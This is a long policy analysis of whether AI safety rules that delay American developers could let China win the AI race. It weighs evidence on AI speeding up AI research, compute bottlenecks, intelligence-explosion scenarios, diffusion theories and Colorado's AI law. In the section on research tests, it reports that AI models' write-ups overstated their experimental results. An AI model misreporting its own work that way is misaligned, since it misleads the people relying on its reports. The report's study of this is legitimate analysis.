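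METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its progress. But METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

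Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. Companies use compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and METR's remark about training compute doesn't show how much the extra experiments contributed. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The separation is partly an accounting choice, since Anthropic might not have wanted the chips without the AI. But it matters for how far the feedback can go, because a company can't copy chips the way it copies software.

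### How much faster the researchers are

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Overall progress comes from larger training runs and better software. If each normally contributes half and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Better software in turn requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments follows its old path, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to get through four to nine times as much work. (With the exponents that Tadepalli uses, the range is about 3.5 to 7.4.)

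Cotra also expects discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimates that the speed-up needed by now is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but those reports deserve some doubt. If a researcher spends a tenth of the week on things AI can't speed up, such as deciding what to study or waiting for an experiment to finish, AI could make the researcher at most ten times faster, even if it did everything else instantly.

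Code records give a lower but firmer figure. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The acceleration was larger than some specialists expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose research formula Tadepalli borrows, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

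### What an extrapolation shows

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One way to get such a date is to use the formula for growth that feeds on itself, in which the growth rate at time *t* is 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*) and *T* is the date when growth becomes infinite. A measured rise in the growth rate is then enough to calculate *T*. The table does this for METR's figures, assuming that each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in capability.

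| Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) | Where the figure comes from | Date at which the formula runs to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Top of METR's confidence interval | February 2027 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | Autumn 2027 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the confidence interval | Late 2028 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | Mid-2029 |
| 1.1 | Lowest of the alternative analyses | About 2039 |

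These dates are poor forecasts. Two average speeds can't establish the shape of AI's growth curve, and a single jump followed by steady growth at the new pace would fit them equally well. But the table shows that the value of a lead depends heavily on a small difference in measurement. At 1.9, a six-month lead would mean a capability ratio of about 1.5 in the autumn of 2026 and 7 by the following September, while at 1.1 the same lead would hardly matter for a decade.

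Other data point to dates near the early end of the table. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's records of how much research AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This measure is separate from the index, but it comes from the same company and is also an extrapolation.

Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. It had earlier told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. As Cotra explains, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future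 models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic was past the threshold. The company's statement adds little to METR's evidence about the past year, because an expectation is enough to meet the test. But it shows what people who can see the unreleased models expect, and they put it in a document that investors rely on.

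### What the models could not invent

AI has done much worse on tests of whether it can do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which a model has to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

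The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method. The test covered one technique, and a model might do better on another.

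An earlier study had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In a follow-up essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team says the agents lacked creativity and judgment, which more targeted training might or might not fix.

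The AI company Prime Intellect ran a contest with the narrower goal of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up other people's solutions. Models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the rest at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. But none found a fundamentally new method, and everything in the winning entries resembled published work.

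These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. A company can move much faster if AI writes its code, runs its experiments and tunes known methods, even if people still supply the new ideas. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

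As long as people supply the ideas, they slow the feedback loop, and AI research can't keep accelerating as it does in the formula. There is good evidence that AI research is accelerating, but much weaker evidence that the acceleration will run away. But models newer than Fable 5 are already in use, and a test from October can't show how long people will be needed to supply the ideas.

Even the present, partial speed-up probably favours the United States. Prime Intellect also entered Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its contest, where it apparently did much worse than Anthropic's two models. If better models make better research assistants, the leader's research speeds up first, and followers who can use only released models have weaker assistants. METR's figures concern one American company, though, so they don't measure how much AI is speeding up research in China.

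### Whether compute limits the feedback

Even if AI eventually took over all AI research, it would still need chips to test its ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the resulting dispute. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, which finds still better algorithms, until several years of progress happen in one without any increase in hardware. Others agree that progress would speed up but expect a shortage of compute, or increasingly difficult discoveries, to prevent such an explosion.

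Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the compute objection with a formula that economists use for production. If labour and compute carry equal weight, it is

research speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute, and adding enough AI researchers can make research arbitrarily fast. When ρ is below zero, research speed has a ceiling however many researchers there are. Forethought plots ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of about 32 times the original speed. The table applies the formula to two other values of ρ, with compute held fixed.

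| Amount of research labour | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 4 |

The evidence from Anthropic can't yet settle which column is right. Cotra estimates that researchers work perhaps ten times as fast and that software improves two to three times as fast. All three columns are close to that range in the first row and diverge only when AI labour grows much further. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli supposes, its experience shows even less about what happens when compute is fixed.

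METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration over the next year. That is useful, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding also covers only a short period, and a limit that starts to matter at a hundred times the old amount of labour would not show up at ten times.

Takeoff can be fast even if the research speedup hits a ceiling. At 32 times the old speed, a year's software progress would take eleven days, and at four times, it would take three months. If a ceiling held AI's overall growth steady at four times its old rate, a six-month lead would mean a capability ratio of about 18, up from about 2 at the old rate. Compute limits would have to be quite severe, or discoveries much harder to make, for a lead to give no larger an advantage than it did before AI contributed to the research.

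Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a different problem. Much of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. Suppose a new design saves 5 percent of the compute in a small run but 80 percent in a huge one. An automated researcher that could run only small experiments would probably discard it. Someone has to pay for a large run to discover the design's value, and clever reasoning is not much of a substitute.

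Epoch AI also thinks that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. It finds an explosion plausible but uncertain, partly because earlier analyses contained errors with opposite effects. Some of them underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look too unlikely, but they also left out innovations that depend on scale, which made it look too likely.

### What the answer means for the country with more chips

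If compute is a hard limit, the American advantage in chips becomes an advantage in research speed that China can't remove by building smarter AI. In Forethought's formula, multiplying both labour and compute by ten makes research ten times as fast. AI researchers run on chips, so an American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could also have 3.5 times the research labour, and so work 3.5 times as fast. Parrack's estimate of the speed advantage is lower, at 1.9 times. With either advantage, the US could make up a few months lost to a safety rule.

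Innovations that depend on scale would help the leader further. A Chinese company that copied one would gain little if it couldn't afford a training run large enough to benefit from it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

If AI labour can easily replace compute, chips matter less and timing matters more. A Chinese company with a modest number of chips could pull away from larger American rivals if its AI was the first to do research well without people. The US is more likely to build such an AI first, since it has better models. But a delay longer than its lead would be much more dangerous, because the US could no longer count on its chips to regain the lead.

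The two possibilities also call for different rules. Tadepalli argues that if research compute plays a large role, the case for regulation that restricts it is stronger, because the restriction then acts on one of the main causes of the acceleration. But such a cap gives up the advantage that would otherwise protect the American lead. If Larsen and Dean's cap cut the share of compute an American company uses for research from 64 percent to 15 percent while a Chinese company kept using 64 percent, the American company would have only 82 percent as much research compute as the Chinese one, even with 3.5 times as much compute in total.

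At equal model quality, that would make American research 82 percent as fast as Chinese research under a hard compute limit, and about 91 percent as fast under the square-root rule. The US would lose one to two months of its lead each year, so a six-month lead could last three years or more. But those figures hold only while growth is steady. If recursive self-improvement was already under way when the cap took effect, China's slight speed advantage would compound, and the US might have to loosen the cap within months.

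## Whether the best model or the widest use decides who wins

A waiting period or a compute cap delays American models, but that delay can lose the US the race only if having the best model decides who wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the best model will decide it. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argues that the country that leads on superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of "mere months" could be enough if AI improves very quickly. Some other writers think the competition has no end, so nobody can win it for good. Others think the country that uses AI most widely will win.

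### Making a short lead permanent

In Aschenbrenner's account, a lead in AI becomes military power because the leading country can run billions of automated scientists and engineers, which do a century of military research in less than a decade. Robots take over physical work, and robot factories build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leader can then find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and shoot down any remaining missiles, so even a nuclear power can no longer deter it.

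His example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

A simple calculation shows how long a lead in AI would have to be to match that. If military research runs *k* times as fast as normal in both countries, then

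technology gap in years = *k* × lead in years

| Speed of military research (normal = 1) | Gap from an eight-month lead | The same, after a two-month US delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 13 years | 10 years |
| 40 | 27 years | 20 years |

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a country would need to be two or three years ahead in AI to match the coalition's advantage, and Aschenbrenner's main claim is indeed about a lead of "a year or two or three". For an eight-month lead to be enough, research would have to go 30 to 45 times as fast as normal. Software research might speed up that much, but engineers would still need time to build and test weapons, however clever the designer is.

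Armies also need weapons in large numbers. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two equal economies both grew by 30 percent a year, one eight months behind the other, the leading economy would be only 19 percent larger. China also starts with 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, according to Klaassen and McDonald's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026). A few months' lead in models would therefore not give America a large lead in production unless its factory output grew much faster than 30 percent a year.

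A lead of a few months is most likely to matter in hacking, because hacking needs no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces before anyone had built a new weapon. Anthropic expects that a government could start using a model's new military abilities within weeks. A lead in hacking shrinks as defenders fix security flaws. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But a rival without such a model would have to wait to do the same.

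Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that many of China's nuclear systems don't run on networks, so an AI could not easily disable them by hacking. Aschenbrenner expects missile defence to improve enormously, and says defenders stopped "99%" of the 300 missiles in Iran's attack on Israel. But at that rate three missiles would still get through, and with nuclear warheads they could destroy three cities. A president would have to be almost certain of stopping every missile, without having tested the defences in a real nuclear war.

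The leader would also have to use its advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that a military lead becomes permanent only if its holder conquers the rival, destroys its ability to do AI research, or threatens it with annihilation. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did none of these things to the Soviet Union, and it might be just as unwilling to do them to China. A US lead of a few months would therefore probably end with China catching up. There is still reason to fear a Chinese lead, because Beijing might be less restrained.

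A country that expects to lose permanently has a strong reason to strike first. Aschenbrenner himself expects each side to have a big incentive to disable the other's data centers before the other can build drone swarms or missile defences. Arbel and Tokson warn that the threatened country might even use its nuclear weapons. The leader would have to avoid a war during those months.

Aschenbrenner thinks America may have to stop for something like six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, and he wants a lead of about two years so that it has time to do so. With a two-month lead, he writes, it would have no margin for safety. His argument therefore supports chip controls and tighter security much more strongly than it supports opposing the current state laws, which by Alexander's estimate would use up less than 1 percent of a two-year lead.

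### A contest with no finish line

In 2023, Alexander asked on Astral Codex Ten who had won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars, and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because America's rivals had slightly less stealthy planes, just as a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI.

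He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, but argues that anyone who expects one should worry at least as much about control. If AI went from slightly above human ability to far beyond it overnight, nobody could correct its mistakes along the way. He complains that some people call AI an ordinary technology when the subject is safety and a decisive one when the subject is China. That is a fair criticism of politicians who dismiss the extreme risks but still talk as though coming second would be fatal. It doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, who takes both the race and the danger seriously.

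Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's discoveries spread to its rivals and speed them up too. In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They grant that some leads last for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and practical skills that rivals can't get from a published paper. America's advantage in compute is of this kind, so it could outlast many short leads in models.

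They also doubt that the first company to build a better model will keep its customers, since people can switch models easily. If they are right, delaying a product should make little difference to the market a few years later.

Anthropic likewise thinks the word "race" gives the false impression that one side will reach a finish line and win conclusively. It still wants America well ahead by 2028, because it expects the leading countries to set the rules and norms for AI.

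Falling behind can be dangerous even in a contest that never ends. In *AI Race*, a reply to the 2023 call for a pause, Prasad and Welch compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Neither country could win for good, but Germany feared a British attack whenever its own navy was weaker. Prasad and Welch worry that if China drew level with America but did not expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might move against Taiwan while he had the chance.

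On this view, the danger passes once America is ahead again. A temporary danger is easier to guard against than permanent defeat, for instance by keeping more forces near Taiwan. The warning Bauschard cites is that China might instead attack because America was pulling ahead. Both fears are plausible, and both are reasons to avoid sudden changes in the lead.

### How great powers rise

Prasad and Welch also point out that Germany and Japan began the Second World War with better-performing forces but lost to the larger industrial base of the Allies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise puts the wider economy ahead of the best technology. His theory of great powers concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, are useful in many industries and make other inventions more valuable. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy gains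 the most from it, whoever invented it.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it used machines in many trades. Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late 19th century, but America overtook Britain by spreading the use of machine tools. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, while American firms of all kinds adopted computers faster. In each case, Ding mainly credits schools and training that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers.

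In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), Ding uses the Soviet Union to warn against judging countries by counting their inventions. He describes a comparison of countries in nine areas of technology, in which the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering technologies and last at adopting them. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country, but its productivity growth was about to slump.

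Ding thought China had a similar weakness. It ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2020 and 2021, it had only 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. In his 2025 reply to the reviewers, Ding still considered the US well positioned to win the contest to spread AI.

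If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, a two-month delay to the best model is trivial. Drezner objects that such long lags make the theory hard for governments to use, because the causes of a change in power come decades before the change itself. But the same lags also make a short safety delay unlikely to decide the outcome.

Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his work concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. His theory therefore does not refute Aschenbrenner, whose argument is about weapons. Two of the reviewers, Wei and Solingen, also ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI agents can rebuild a company's software and teach its staff, a country's shortage of engineers matters less, and the lag could shrink from decades to years.

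Better models can also spread faster because they are more reliable. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the task 37 percent of the time, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time finishes it 90 percent of the time. A company would probably use only the second model. For long tasks like this, the country with the best model may also get the widest use. A slightly worse but much cheaper model will often do for short tasks that people check anyway.

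### China's factories and robots

China's government has prioritized deploying AI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that China's AI+ Initiative covers manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Robotics is among the main targets of a new $138 billion state-guided venture capital fund.

The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers are testing such robots on their assembly lines. China can draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and phone parts to make more. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, but Chan doubts they can match China's production.

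Klaassen and McDonald think China may already be years ahead in deployment. They report that it installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and uses DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals. These numbers show that China is good at automation, but they are weaker evidence that it leads in deploying AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and a hospital that has installed a model may hardly use it. If AI could control the robots well, they would become much more valuable, and China would have the factories to build more.

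Anthropic considers the intelligence of models the most important part of the competition, but it takes seriously the possibility that wider use could decide who wins. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but the US lead in models is not enough because China puts its models to better use in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

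### Which country uses AI more?

Published figures conflict on whether AI use is more widespread in the US or China. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) cites an official Chinese report that put the country's users at more than 700 million, over half the population, by the end of June 2026.

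Rapid growth explains part of the difference, since Microsoft's estimate is older, but differences in method probably explain more. Microsoft relies partly on data from Windows computers and adjusts for other devices, which is a poor way to count people who use AI on Chinese phones. The Chinese figure may count anyone who has tried a chatbot, and an official body has some reason to report a large number.

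Having the best models is evidently not enough to put a country first in use. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, which put the country 21st in the world, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). By the second quarter the share had risen to 33 percent but the rank had not changed, according to Microsoft figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, though it builds far fewer leading models than America.

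China probably has more users than America on either count. Its population is about four times as large, so even Microsoft's 15.4 percent would be more than twice as many people as 26.3 percent of Americans. But user numbers are little help in answering Ding's question of how far AI has changed the way people produce things. In the Chinese report, 76 percent of users had AI answer questions. For America, Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT finding that 95 percent of companies' AI projects had no measurable effect on profit. Neither country has yet shown that wide use of AI has made its economy much more productive.

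### Running AI takes chips too

A country can have hundreds of millions of chatbot users without many chips. Suppose someone asks ten questions a day and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second through an eight-hour shift produces 1.44 million tokens, 144 times as many. As companies move from asking AI questions to giving it whole jobs, the number of chips limits how much AI they can use.

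America has the advantage here. If it has nine times China's compute, as Parrack estimates, and a quarter of its population, it has about 36 times as much compute per person. Chan reports that four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly in competition with one another, and that Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. China's compute is growing quickly from a smaller base. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) gives an official figure of 2,185 exaflops for the country's AI compute in June, 177 percent more than a year earlier.

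Chinese companies also try to get by with less compute. Many of their models use only a small part of the network for each token, which makes them cheaper to run. Spotting faulty parts on an assembly line takes far less compute than running an agent that writes software all day. China could therefore do very well in factory automation with few chips and still fall behind in automated office work, research and hacking.

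### Rules for users and rules for developers

Krishnan used Colorado's 2024 AI Act as his example of rules that slow deployment, but Colorado repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it had taken effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new act, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results.

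The act covers AI that influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) lists the duties. A developer must tell its business customers what the system is for, where it fails and what kinds of data went into it. A business that uses the system must keep records and notify people before using it on them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The list does not include the yearly impact assessments of the 2024 act. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 businesses normally get 60 days to fix a violation.

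How hard this will be depends on rules that the attorney general had not finished by late October. Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He complained that the state had published no cost estimate. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Technology and banking groups also objected to the short deadline, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy group, wanted stronger rules.

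The act's status is a little uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because xAI sued in April over the earlier act. But 18 days after that report, the Chamber still treated January 1 as the date businesses had to prepare for.

A small duty on thousands of businesses can create more work in total than a large duty on a few developers. The highest estimate Rinehart got for New York's original frontier bill was 2,810 hours of work in the first year. If ten developers each needed that long, the total would be 28,100 hours, compared with a million if 10,000 Colorado businesses needed only 100 hours each. A large bank would hardly notice 100 hours, but a small letting agency might stop using AI and go back to a spreadsheet. A developer with billions in revenue is much less likely to give up on AI because of a reporting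 duty.

Colorado's act might still have little effect on the race, because the state has less than 2 percent of the American population and the act covers decisions that affect individuals. It does not slow factory robots, drones, coding agents or systems that plan deliveries. The risk to deployment would be greater if many states passed different versions and national companies had to follow all of them.

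| Measure | Delay to building models | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and tests under SB 53 | Days | Almost none |
| Waiting period before a model may do AI research | Up to a few months | Small at first, since companies can sell the model meanwhile |
| Research compute cap | About a year | Possibly faster at first, since more chips serve customers |
| Ban on releasing a model | Small | Users wait until it ends |
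| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Almost none | More work for each business it covers |

How much the research compute cap would hurt the US depends heavily on what counts as winning. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner would see it as the most damaging measure in the table, while someone who agrees with Ding might welcome it for a few years, although delaying better models would eventually slow their use too.

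### Would safety rules make people use AI more?

Klaassen and McDonald argue that rules can speed up deployment, because people resist technology they don't trust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. To build trust, they suggest measures such as independent testing, open rules about how organisations use AI, and help for workers who lose their jobs.

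International comparisons don't support a simple link between trust and use. The two writers report that trust is highest in low-income countries and lowest in rich ones. But in Microsoft's second-quarter figures, 28.8 percent of working-age people in the global North use AI, compared with 16.2 percent in the global South. Income and internet access matter more than trust. Trust may still explain differences in use between equally rich countries, or between two hospitals in the same city.

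It is also unclear whether safety laws create trust. Klaassen and McDonald attribute China's high figure mostly to decades of new technology visibly improving people's lives, and China's AI companies publish fewer safety tests than American ones. A right to human review might reassure someone whose bank uses AI to judge loan applications. A frontier developer's report on catastrophic risks seems less likely to reassure them and might even alarm them.

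But the gain would not have to be large to offset the delay. American use rose by 1.7 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, or about a tenth of a point every five days. If the 2025 state laws persuaded one more American adult in a thousand to use AI, they would bring adoption forward by about five days, roughly as long as Alexander thinks they delay the models. Nobody has measured whether the laws have this effect. A serious accident could easily set adoption back by more than that, so the strongest argument that safety rules help deployment is that they might prevent one.

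## How the answer changes with the assumptions

A rule that delays American companies by two months could be harmless or disastrous, depending on how far ahead they are when the lead matters most, how much the rule also delays China, and what coming first is worth. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and readers can put their own assumptions into the same formulas.

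### The chance that China comes first

The calculation starts with the lead the US would have, without any new rule, when AI reaches whatever level of ability turns out to matter. If the best guess is six months, and the uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of four months, there is about a two-thirds chance that the lead is between two and ten months. Six months is the middle of the range given by the AI Futures Project, and a little less than the eight months estimated from tests in late 2026. The spread is wide because events before then could change the lead. For example, the US might sell China better chips, or someone might steal an American company's best model.

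The part of the curve below zero represents the cases where China comes first even if the US passes no rule. Zero is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so on a normal curve China has a 6.7 percent chance of coming first this way.

With a delay, China also comes first whenever the US lead would have been shorter than the time lost. In general,

chance that China is first = Φ((US delay × (1 − passed-on share) − average lead) ÷ standard deviation)

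where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations from its average. For a two-month delay that doesn't slow China at all, the calculation is (2 − 6) ÷ 4 = −1, and Φ(−1) is 15.9 percent. A 6-day delay is 0.2 months, which gives −1.45 and 7.4 percent. If half of the two months passes on to China, the US loses only one month of its lead, and the chance is 10.6 percent.

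| US delay | Lead lost | China first, if the average lead is 6 months | China first, if the average lead is 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.7% | 40% |
| 6 days | 0.2 months | 7.4% | 42% |
| Two months, half passed on | 1 month | 10.6% | 50% |
| Two months | 2 months | 15.9% | 60% |
| A year, half passed on | 6 months | 50% | 89% |
| A year | 12 months | 93% | Almost 100% |

If the US leads by six months on average, a six-day delay changes who comes first in about one case in 150. A two-month delay changes it in one case in 11, and a one-year delay that China doesn't match changes it in nearly seven cases in eight.

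The last column assumes that China has almost caught up. In that case, a two-month delay makes China the favourite. A six-day delay adds only about two percentage points to China's chance of winning, though that is three times what it adds when the average US lead is six months. Someone who believes the race is this close should worry mostly about the 40 percent chance that China wins without any delay, because repealing every safety rule would not reduce it.

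At least for short delays, the shape of the probability curve for the US lead matters less than its average. If the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to two years, a six-day delay adds 0.8 percentage points to China's chance of winning and a two-month delay adds eight, compared with 0.7 and nine under the normal curve. A one-year delay gives China a 50 percent chance, compared with 93 percent under the normal curve, mainly because the average lead is longer, at 12 months.

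The answer also depends on which level of ability decides the race, because some rules delay later milestones more than earlier ones. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by two months, which gives China a 15.9 percent chance of winning. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which would raise China's chance to 32 percent if the US lead is still six months on average. They estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay if it applied throughout takeoff, which would put China's chance at about 12 percent.

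### A lasting cut in speed

A rule that slows research for as long as it is in force needs a different calculation. With *R* months of work left at normal speed and a lead of *L* months, American companies stay first if their speed *s*, as a fraction of normal, meets the condition given earlier:

*s* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *L*)

With 24 months of work left and a six-month lead, the American companies must work at more than 80 percent of normal speed (24 ÷ 30) to finish first. At exactly 80 percent, they take 30 months and finish level with China.

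| Work left at normal speed | Lowest speed that keeps the US first, with a six-month lead | China first if the US works at 90% of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 9% |
| 12 months | 67% | 12% |
| 24 months | 80% | 20% |
| 60 months | 91% | 57% |

The last column uses the uncertain lead again, with its average of six months and standard deviation of four. A 10 percent cut in speed is a modest risk if the decisive level of ability is a year away, but it makes China the favourite if that level is five years away. (Nobody should be as sure about the lead in five years as about the lead in one. A wider spread would bring the 57 percent closer to 50.)

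If the size of its lead is uncertain, the US also has less room to slow down than the formula suggests. If American companies do two years' worth of work at 80 percent of their normal speed, China has an even chance of coming first. To keep that chance at 10 percent, they would have to work at between 96 and 97 percent of normal speed. But if half of the American delay passes on to China, the US can take 12 extra months instead of six before it uses up a six-month lead. The speed at which it would lose its lead then falls from 80 percent of normal to 67 percent.

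The passed-on share probably won't stay constant during a long slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a trailing country that advances by doing its own research and by absorbing what the leader knows. Absorption closes about a tenth of the gap in ability each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. A country that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

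If the leader keeps working but progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the leader will eventually fall behind unless it finishes first. The follower's own research is slow at first, supplying only 19 percent of its initial progress in Gan's example, but it speeds up as the follower's chips and AI improve. Gan chose the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so the 12-month figure is not independent evidence for those estimates.

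### Takeoff, deployment and the length of the delay

Coming first matters much more in some futures than in others. The next table shows how much delays of three lengths would likely harm the US position, given two speeds of takeoff and two views of what gives a country its advantage. It assumes the rules apply to AI developers, not to businesses that use AI.

| Takeoff and what decides | Days | Months | A year |
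|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, models decide | Negligible: the best US model is very slightly worse at any given time | Small: US products lose some of their edge, but the US can win it back | Serious but reversible: China probably leads for a while, and more US chips help to close the gap |
| Gradual, deployment decides | None: businesses take far longer than this to adopt a new model | Very small: companies still have plenty to do with existing models | Moderate: AI reliable enough for long tasks arrives later |
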